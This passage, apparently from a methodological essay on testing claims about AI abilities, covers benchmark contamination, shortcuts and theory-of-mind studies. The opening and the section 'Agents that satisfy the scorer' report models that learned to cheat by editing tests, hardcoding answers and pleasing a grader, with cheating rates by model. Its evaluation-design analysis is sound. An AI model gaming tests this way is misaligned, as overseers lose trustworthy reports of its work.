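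The prediction could have failed, and on some measures the support was weak. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but the results on the other two were mixed. All the o3 versions also came from a single training run, so the trend might not appear in another. Two other models provide some independent support. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them with rewards for passing software tests, and they had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift was only 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original, which matches Redwood's impression that this model had learned to seek rewards less strongly.

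## Ruling out memorised answers

How much contamination weakens a claim depends on exactly what the training data contained. GSM8K's problem about sharing out Beth's cookies, whose answer is 6, can illustrate three cases:

- The data contains the problem word for word, with its answer. The model can then output "6" without doing any arithmetic, so a correct answer is almost no evidence that it can solve word problems.
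- The data contains a near copy, such as a translation, a blog post explaining the solution, or the same problem about Tom and his muffins. The answer is still 6, and a new wording may not expose the leak.
- The data contains thousands of other sharing problems with different numbers. The model still has to produce a new answer, so success supports a claim about problems of this type. It is weaker evidence for a claim about reasoning in general.

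Nwadike and colleagues call it "task contamination" when the practice problems come from the benchmark's own training set. GSM8K has a training set, and developers may use it openly.

A partial leak can have a fairly small effect on the total score. Suppose a model would solve 60% of a benchmark unaided, but 10% of the items have leaked and it gets all of those right. It will score 64%, which could change its rank among similar models but would not make a weak model look excellent.

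### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the test items in the training text. Developers often delete documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark. Outsiders can do a similar search only if the developer has published the training data, and most developers have not.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) built a tool that looks up passages in a model's entire pretraining text. For Olmo 3, the index took up 52 terabytes and needed between 60,000 and 70,000 hours of processor time to build. As a check, the team took 360 passages from three training collections, and the tool found all of them.

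An exact search misses paraphrases and translations, and a search of pretraining text also misses anything the developer added in post-training. Exact searches can also raise false alarms. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers, 826 appeared word for word in Olmo 3's training text, so finding a short question there is weak evidence that the model memorised the answer, unless the answer is nearby.

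If a model's training data is secret, a tester can search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the top search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, and 13.8% of the questions met both conditions. The search shows that these questions were easy to find online, but not whether any particular model trained on them.

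### Asking the model to fill the gaps

A tester can also probe the model itself by hiding a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, telling the model which option is right, and asking for the missing text. A model that has never seen the question is unlikely to produce the exact wording of the wrong option.

Reddy M and Karmakar tried this on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In a second probe, they hid the longest substantial word in the question. On average, the models passed at least one of the two probes on 72.5% of the questions.

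That figure is a poor estimate of how many questions the models had memorised. A model that is good at next-token prediction can often fill a gap in a question it has never seen. It can also guess a hidden wrong option, for instance if the other options are 1914, 1916 and 1918. The test required only half of the hidden option's tokens to match, and the models reproduced the option exactly in 14.2% of cases. To interpret any of these figures, a tester would need to run the same probes on newly written questions in the same style and see how often the models succeed.

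A model can also fail the probe even if it has seen the item, because it may have learned the answer without being able to recite the question. Failing the probe is therefore weaker evidence that the test is clean than passing it is that the item leaked.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI gave this kind of recall as one of two reasons for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard programming test. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks is based on a real bug in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass hidden tests.

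According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the benchmark's tests reject correct work. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name.

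The other reason was contamination. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by giving GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get the model to reproduce them. All three models reproduced original repairs or exact details of some task descriptions. Gemini reproduced details of one task's description and repair when given only the task's identification number.

Incomplete task descriptions and memorised answers make each other worse. If a test checks for something that the description leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that has to solve the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

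The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark (82 of 500). A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so better programming ability could raise it only slightly without help from memorised answers.

This evidence doesn't show that most of the models' successes came from memory. GPT-5's prompts were designed to extract the repairs, and models recite much less in ordinary use. Barmina and colleagues found that three open models reproduced far less training text after ordinary sentences than after the opening of a training document. OpenAI's evidence discredits the benchmark as a measure of progress among the best models, but it doesn't show that those models can't program.

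OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because leaks there were rarer and less complete. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

### Comparing items from before and after the cutoff

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date. If the model does much better on items published before that date than on later ones, it may have memorised some of the older items. Testers can make this comparison without access to the training data.

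Comparing older and newer test items can mislead because the newer ones may be harder. In Apple's comparison of ordinary and reasoning models, the gap between the two was wider on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one. Leaked answers to the 2024 exam could explain this, but so could a harder exam in 2025. Testing people on both exams would help separate these explanations, as would testing a model whose training ended before either exam appeared.

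The dates can also mislead. A new exam may reuse an old problem, and a developer may quote the cutoff for pretraining even though post-training used later data. If a model can search the web, it effectively has no cutoff.

### Writing new items to match an old test

GSM1k controls for difficulty more carefully. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, had people write new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote new ones with that number. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the team kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

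The team checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older models, whose training data predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

Some models from 2024 and earlier lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. With sets of this size, chance could easily produce a gap of a point or two for a single model, so the pattern across whole families is more convincing evidence.

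Even the models with large drops had not simply memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it is more likely that a sufficiently strong model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

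They also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. These probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop, which suggests that leaked test problems explain only part of the drop. One of the models with the largest drops assigned relatively low probabilities to the GSM8K problems. Its developers may have trained it on similar material, or kept whichever version scored best on GSM8K. Another family of models, whose training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no drop.

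The method cannot detect whether a model has trained heavily on one type of problem. A model trained on a million GSM8K-style problems should do equally well on the old and new sets, because the new problems are designed to resemble the old ones.

### Private items and items made by a program

Once a new test question is published, later models may have memorised its answer. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and promised to release it in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. But testing a company's model usually means sending the company the questions and trusting it not to train on them. The team never sent some of its finished problems to anyone. If a later model did much better on the problems the team had sent than on the unsent ones, that would suggest a leak.

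Keeping problems private also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer key, and it does not keep a test difficult for long. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 82.93% on 41 private problems from the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the newer model on that level. Memorising published answers would not explain such scores unless the private problems leaked or closely resembled public ones.

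A program can produce a new item for every run by putting new numbers into a template or building a puzzle from random parts. It can also compute the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that such programs cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, since they often vary only the numbers. A model may still have been trained on the template or on output from the same program. Altered items can also expose shortcuts, which are a separate problem from memorised answers.

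### Chess positions of increasing strangeness

Chess lets a tester vary how much the training data could help. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, January 2026, later extended) used three sets of 500 positions. The first set came from openings that each appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of strong players' games. For the second, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position in the database. For the third, it placed pieces at random, subject to a few basic rules.

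The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. These are the shares of legal moves, when the models gave them as a starting square and a destination:

| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Pieces scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 72% | 32% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97% | 79% | 35% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 88% |

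Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same trend when the team tested them in March 2026 at their lowest reasoning settings. On the scattered positions, 52% of Gemini's answers and 72% of Claude's contained no legal move. Claude's figure is partly due to a 1,024-token limit, which cut off 200 of its 500 answers. Excluding those answers, the figure is 54%.

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence that models generalise poorly, because the rules are the same in every position. They expect a person would slow down on a strange board but still follow the rules. That is plausible, but no people attempted these positions.

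The scattered positions differ from the openings in more than familiarity. The side to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the openings, and a player in check must deal with it immediately. Depending on the model, positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on scattered boards. When GPT-5 used moderate reasoning and its side was not in check, fewer than 1% of its moves on these boards were illegal. The team accepts that it found an association and cannot show that unfamiliarity caused the errors.

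Its conclusion about reasoning is less convincing. GPT-5's relative improvement per 1,000 tokens of reasoning was smaller on stranger positions, and the team suggests that reasoning mainly helps models exploit what they have memorised. But the model used about 17,000 tokens on a scattered position and 3,400 on an opening. Harder problems need more work, so we would expect a lower return per token even from a system that was really calculating. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 also made a legal move in all 500 positions from random play, none of which was in the database.

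The study supports a claim only about the models it tested, especially when they reasoned very little. Nobody appears to have repeated it with the leading models of late 2026. Newer models can solve difficult chess puzzles, and The Aggregate Digest lists a score of 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set from the research group Epoch AI. But those puzzles are not scattered positions, so the score does not show whether the gap has closed.

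### Answers that nobody had published

The strongest evidence against pure recall comes from problems whose answers were not available to copy. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess. Contributors often changed part of a calculation from one of their own papers. A leading expert could typically solve each problem in a day or less.

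GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web and run code, for under $3 each on average. Without the web, it solved 46. In both conditions it failed to find an equation that would produce a given curve, a problem no other model solved either.

Recall and calculation can lead to different answers, as they did on a problem about a type of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper had solved a similar case in five dimensions. Astra solved the four-dimensional problem, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got it wrong.

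On several other problems, the team first marked Astra wrong, then found mistakes in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched the solutions after the experts corrected them, so it could not have copied those answers from a leak of the original solutions.

Memory still contributed a great deal. Astra lost only three problems without the web, although many problems in the set depend on formulas from the research literature that the prompt did not include. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of that literature. They also cannot rule out some leakage, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. Astra had only one attempt at each problem in each condition, and 49 successes out of 50 gives a 95% Wilson interval from about 90% to nearly 100%.

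Open problems in mathematics are a stronger safeguard against memorised answers, because nobody has the answer yet. Chandra and colleagues list two famous ones that AI agents solved in 2026: the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and a conjecture in percolation theory, which studies how connected paths form in a random network. Both solutions have proofs in which a computer program checked every step. A test can use this kind of check in place of an answer key, which an open problem doesn't have.

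OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the proof's method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the system still had to produce a complete proof, but it would be false to claim that it found the method on its own.

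A solved open problem shows that a system can do at least one thing that recall cannot explain. But companies announce their successes and seldom report how many other problems they tried, so readers cannot tell how reliably the system solves such problems.

How much searching the system did also matters. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent. The result supports a claim about a large system using an enormous amount of computation, but it is little evidence of what one model would do with one request.

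The ability also doesn't necessarily extend to other parts of research. Chandra and colleagues say that agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite solving nearly all of the team's problems. In the team's experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a related, easier problem when the original proves too hard. The team had no measurements to support this and notes that other researchers may have had different experiences.

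### When remembering is part of the ability

Some claims are partly about what a model remembers. A claim that a model knows medicine or law, for example, requires it to recall facts that nobody can work out from first principles, such as a drug's maximum dose or the deadline for filing a lawsuit. The tester only needs to rule out that the model has memorised the exam question and would fail if a patient or client described the same situation differently.

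Reddy M and Karmakar looked for memorised answers by rewording 100 MMLU questions. When they replaced names with indirect descriptions, the six models' average accuracy on law questions fell from 63.5% to 43.7%. The models may have relied on familiar wording, but there were only about 17 law questions, and the models also had to work out what each description referred to. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its own accuracy across all subjects rose by 8.9 points on the plain paraphrases, so some of the changes in accuracy may be due to the rewriting or chance.

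A better test of legal knowledge would use new cases, so that the model has to recall a rule and apply it to facts it has not seen. It should include recently changed rules, because the model may have memorised the old version. The claim also has to specify whether the model may look things up, because doing so reduces how much it needs to recall.

If the range of facts is small enough, a tester can check all of them. For example, a hospital that uses 400 drugs could ask a model for the maximum dose of each one, in several wordings. It would not matter whether those questions were in the training data, because the hospital would not be using the score to predict the model's answers about other drugs.

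## Ruling out shortcuts and lucky successes

New items stop a model from reciting memorized answers, but it can still get them right by using a rule that has little to do with the ability being tested. Suppose the answer to every word problem containing "altogether" is the sum of the numbers in it. A model that adds whenever it sees that word will do well even on new problems. To detect this, a tester has to change the items so that the rule and the ability lead to different answers.

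### The two-sided test

Harding and Sharadin count a model as having an ability if it reliably succeeds when it "tries", and they give a behavioural test for whether an output counts as trying. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task and stay the same when the tester changes only things that don't.

In the problem about Beth's cookies, 16 people share four batches of two dozen, so each person gets six. If the number of batches changes from four to six, the answer should change to nine. If Beth becomes Tom and the cookies become muffins, the answer should still be six. The test needs both changes, because a model that always outputs "6" would pass the second, and a model that outputs random numbers would nearly always change its answer in response to the first.

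The same method can check a rival explanation. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and then asks for 23 + 34, and the model outputs 57. Replacing "+" with "plus" should make no difference if the model was adding, but will probably change the output if it was picking a number at random.

Altered versions of a question also help detect lucky guesses. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, but only a 1 in 16 chance of being right on the original and three altered versions. However, even a capable model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each version will get all four right only 81% of the time. It is therefore worth running the original question several times first to see how often the model's answer varies without any alteration.

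Harding and Sharadin build the test into a protocol:

1. Fix the task and the success condition, and generate many items.
2. Run every item under several sets of background conditions.
3. Use a test chosen in advance, such as the two-sided one, to decide which outputs are attempts at the task. Set the others aside.
4. Credit the model with the ability if it reliably succeeds on its attempts under at least one set of conditions.

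Suppose a model receives 100 math word problems, makes a genuine attempt at 80 and gets 76 of those right. Its raw score is 76%, and its score on attempts is 95%. If the other 20 outputs were refusals triggered by a harmless word, 95% is probably the better estimate of its ability.

The 95% would be misleading if the 20 problems the model didn't attempt were harder than the rest. If they were all the eight-step problems, the tester would know almost nothing about how the model handles eight steps. Had the model attempted all 100, its score could have been anything from 76% to 96%. The tester could also raise the figure to 100% by deciding, after seeing the answers, that the four wrong ones were too silly to be real attempts. To prevent this, the tester has to define what counts as a real attempt in advance and apply that definition to right answers as well as wrong ones. A customer who needs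 100 problems solved will still get 76 solutions, whatever the reason for the rest.

The two-sided test does not suit every ability. Harding and Sharadin point out that in translation almost any change to a sentence changes the correct output, so there are few irrelevant changes left to test. It can also be unclear how much a memorised item must be reworded before the model can no longer rely on memory. They would only use changes that the model could encounter in the setting the claim covers, so a failure on a Finnish version of the cookie problem would not count against a claim about English versions.

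### Matching words instead of drawing inferences

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a well-known early use of this approach. HANS is a test set for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. After training on examples from the standard benchmark, Google's language model BERT scored 84% on it. The researchers suspected that BERT and three other models were using a shortcut, answering that the first sentence implies the second whenever the first contains all the words of the second.

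This rule was attractive because it was right for 89% of the training examples where all the words overlapped (2,158 supported it and 261 contradicted it).

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. It tests whether a model uses the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The shortcut gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. For example, it wrongly predicts that "The judge called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the judge". HANS also tests two narrower versions of the shortcut, which apply when the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete clause within it.

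All four models were nearly always right where the shortcut worked, but mostly scored below 10% where it failed. BERT scored 0% on pairs like the one about the judge. Guessing would have scored 50%, and a score near zero is much more informative than that because a model has to be following some rule to be wrong so consistently.

Online workers also found HANS fairly hard, scoring 76%, compared with 92% on the standard benchmark in another study. Three linguists scored 97%. But the workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so the shortcut doesn't explain their mistakes.

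These results do not show that BERT was incapable of the task. When the team added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, most of the models did very well on HANS. The improvement only partly carried over to kinds of sentence left out of the added examples. BERT seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. It scored 0% on one group of passive sentences where the implication held, probably because the added examples included many passives where it didn't.

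Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which the same kind of network, trained on the same data, learned either a brittle solution or a more general one, depending on the training settings. So a tester can't assume that a new version of a model relies on the same shortcuts as the old one, or avoids the same ones. We can learn little from HANS about today's chatbots, because the models tested were small and trained for a single task, and its templates have been public since 2019.

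### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

A model might have learned a shortcut much broader than word overlap, such as a procedure that works only for the usual version of a task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by changing the rules of 11 tasks and stating the new rules in the prompt.

One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 28 is 30. In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 46 is 81. In base 9, 5 + 6 is 12, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1, and the answer is 82. The team used only sums whose answer differs between the two systems, so a model doing ordinary addition would get every one wrong. Other tasks involved a version of the Python programming language that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and logic puzzles with false premises, such as "corgis are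 reptiles".

A model might fail just because it misunderstood the new rule, so each task came with an easier check of whether the model understood it. In base 9, for example, the model had to give the number that follows one such as 28. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but it still did consistently worse under the changed rules, as did GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. Some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks the models still beat chance, so some of what they had learned carried over to the new rules.

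Models may do worse on the new versions because those versions are harder. Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty, and that base 11, for instance, has an extra digit to handle. But the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, even though base 16 is further from base 10 and has six unfamiliar digits. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so this pattern is better evidence of an effect of training than the overall drop is.

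It is also unclear how people would do. Most readers could fairly expect to be slow at base 9. Wu and colleagues expect that people might do worse with limited time but could work the problems out if they had enough, though they did not test this. They did give GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples, which narrowed the gap in arithmetic but did not close it.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" concludes that reasoning and reciting can coexist, which seems right because models that did well on the usual version of a task also tended to do well on the altered one. All four models predate those trained with rewards to reason at length, so the sizes of the gaps between the two versions are out of date. Researchers found a smaller effect when o1 decoded a rare cipher, which suggests that such gaps had not disappeared by late 2024.

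### New numbers and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied both kinds of change to GSM8K in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of its problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions that affect the answer, and others with an irrelevant clause. In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

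These are the results for four of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. The three kinds of change support this to very different degrees. Extra conditions make a problem harder for anyone, so the scores in the third column are weak evidence of a shortcut, and o1-preview's scores barely fell when conditions were added.

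The effect of changing the names and numbers in problems is small enough for chance to matter. A score of 87 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.4 points, but Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated the score on the original problems as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, criticised this approach. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they think extensive statistical testing adds little to their main point.

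Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with an analysis that accounts for differences in problem difficulty, and only 8 showed a significant change. The new versions of the problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and for 4 of those 8 models the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range of numbers did not increase much, but they looked at the numbers in the answers and the working, while Długosz and colleagues looked at the numbers in the questions.

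The 8 models did not all fail in the same way. Phi-2 did as well on the new versions as on the old ones when it could write a program and leave the arithmetic to a computer, which suggests that its difficulty was with large numbers. For two other models, the best explanation Długosz and colleagues found was that they relied on patterns learned from the training data.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there was no effect, and a test with 100 original problems will miss small drops. By the original team's count, 21 of the 25 models did unusually well on the original problems, which would be very unlikely if each model's result were an independent coin toss. But the results were not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 problems. If those problems happened to have easy numbers, every model would have benefited.

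The irrelevant clauses caused drops too large for chance to explain, but whether the clauses are really irrelevant is disputed. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 rerun on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The original items with irrelevant clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 judged the added clauses irrelevant in only 117 of the items, and on those the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is within the range of chance.

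GPT-4o is the important case because the rerun used a version from the time of the original study. It lost about 32 points in 2024 but almost none on the 117 items. Since the model was the same, the items must explain the difference. A pupil who reads that five kiwis were small may well think the detail matters to the answer.

There are good reasons not to treat the question as closed. A language model did the filtering, and it may have kept the clauses least likely to mislead language models. It rejected a remark that some items had been on sale for €12 last month, even though most people would probably call that irrelevant to today's price. A second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. With only 117 items, a real drop of a few points could go unnoticed. Having people solve the same problems would show which clauses mislead a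 careful reader.

### Explaining a concept and using it

People who can explain an idea can usually apply it, so examiners often ask for a definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise examples of each concept, produce new ones and edit existing ones.

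The definitions were correct 94% of the time. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no. This is odd because a person who couldn't find a rhyme would normally know it while writing.

When a model had defined a concept correctly, its failure rate was 55% at recognising examples and 40% at producing or editing them. The 55% is on a scale where random guessing scores 100%. Guessing on a two-way choice is wrong half the time, so a 55% failure rate means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

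The result is a good reason not to accept a definition as evidence that a model can use a concept, since definitions are among the easiest things to learn from text. It is weaker evidence that models understand concepts in a way that people don't, since many students can also recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone) and then fail to find one. The seven models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025, so a tester would have to repeat the comparison for a newer model.

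### A long case: theory of mind

Research on whether models can work out what people believe shows how a claim can change as the controls improve. The usual test is a false-belief story. In one example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside. A reader who follows her point of view will expect her to think the bag contains chocolate.

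In February 2023, Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the false-belief tasks it was given, about as many as nine-year-old children. The stories were new, but they followed a form psychologists have used for decades, and a model could do well on them by answering with whatever the label on the container says.

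Ullman replied later that month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one altered story the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. In another she can't read, and in a third she filled the bag herself. GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. In terms of the two-sided test, its answer stayed the same after a change that mattered. Ullman argued that testers should start out sceptical, and that failures like these should outweigh a high average score.

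Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), used much stricter controls. Each of the 40 tasks had eight stories: one with a false belief, three close variants in which the character knows the truth, and the same four with the contents swapped. A model solved a task only if it got all eight right. The same GPT-3.5 model now solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds did in earlier studies.

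Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because eight correct answers are harder to get than one. If GPT-3.5 had a 93% chance of getting each story right, independently of the others, it would have solved 56% of the tasks. It did far worse, which suggests that the controls exposed a real weakness. GPT-4's score of 75% is much harder to explain by a rule about labels, since such a rule fails whenever the character has looked inside.

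Ullman assumes that people would cope with the alterations. Strachan and colleagues checked this in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024). They confirmed that GPT models did badly on altered stories of this kind, but found that their 757 human participants also failed on half of the alterations.

Nobody would conclude that those people lack a theory of mind, since they may have skimmed past the word "transparent", or recognised a familiar kind of story and answered from habit. A model could fail for the same reasons, so a failure on one altered story is weaker evidence than it first seems. People also show in many other situations that they keep track of what others believe, whereas for a model the test may be most of the evidence the tester has. A fair comparison looks at the whole pattern of a model's errors alongside the pattern of people's errors on the same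 stories, preferably with some incentive for the people to read carefully.

Strachan and colleagues also gave models and people a wider set of tests, with 1,907 human participants in all. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs, hints and irony, but did badly on tests of recognising a faux pas. In one faux pas story, Lisa visits a friend who has just put up new curtains, calls them horrible and says she hopes the friend will replace them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 gave no definite answer. Meta's LLaMA2-70B did better than people on the faux pas tests.

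Follow-up questions showed that the first set of scores ranked GPT-4 and LLaMA2 the wrong way round. When the team asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly. Its earlier failure came from excessive caution rather than an inability to draw the inference. LLaMA2 had probably succeeded through a shortcut, because it tended to answer that the character didn't know even in stories that gave no reason to think so.

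Later work tests whether models can use what they say about others' beliefs to predict behaviour or choose actions. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues told models about a shopper who picks up a can of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always said that she was unaware of the mould, but it was right only about half the time on whether she would pay or complain, and about 15% of the time on whether her behaviour was reasonable. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in repeated games. Several open models could predict a very simple opponent's moves, but often did not choose the move that would beat them.

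GPT-5 did much better than its predecessors on stories like the one about the crisps, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for theory of mind in 2025. We therefore can't judge current models by the failures of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But a model that can infer what a character in a short story believes may not do the same in a negotiation, where nobody asks it what the other side believes.

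### Agents that satisfy the scorer

An agent, a model that works through a task by taking actions such as editing files and running programs, can also take a shortcut by changing or exploiting whatever decides its score. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists. If the agent can see the three lists used in the tests, it can store the three answers in the program. It might also edit the tests so that they always pass. Either way, it gets full marks without writing a program that sorts.

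Hidden tests with other lists would catch the stored answers. A tester can also use the two-sided method by putting a wrong answer in one of the visible tests without changing the instructions. A program that sorts correctly will fail that test. If the agent rewrites the program to give the wrong answer, it is trying to pass the test rather than follow the instructions. The instructions need to say that the tests may contain mistakes. Otherwise, the agent could reasonably treat the wrong answer as a requirement, much as GPT-4o may have done with the small kiwis.

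Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates are not estimates for ordinary work, and they leave out any cheating that the company missed.

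A high rate of cheating shows what a model tends to do, but the model might still have been able to do the tasks honestly. It also makes an unchecked score nearly useless. Suppose an agent cheats in 60 of 100 runs, succeeds honestly in 30 and fails honestly in 10. A scorer that misses the cheating will report 90% success, although the agent did the work in only 30% of runs. Harding and Sharadin's protocol doesn't count the 60 cheating runs as attempts at the task, so the success rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. That figure is probably too high, because an agent has the most reason to cheat on the tasks it finds hardest.

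## Looking inside the model for evidence

The two-sided test changes an item and checks whether the answer changes with it, so it can distinguish two explanations of a model's success only if they predict different answers. Suppose one network adds two-digit integers by carrying digits, and another looks up each sum in a table of all 8,100 pairs. Both give the same answer to every item, so no test made of such items can distinguish them.

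Two processes that give the same answers on the tested items may give different answers on others. This matters when a tester wants to predict results on three-digit numbers, or when a test covers only a sample of the items. Evidence from inside the network can help in both cases, and Harding and Sharadin's account allows for it. Success conditions usually apply to a model's outputs, but a tester could also require the model to represent some property of the item, or to perform a certain kind of computation, while it produces the answer.

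### Probing and intervention

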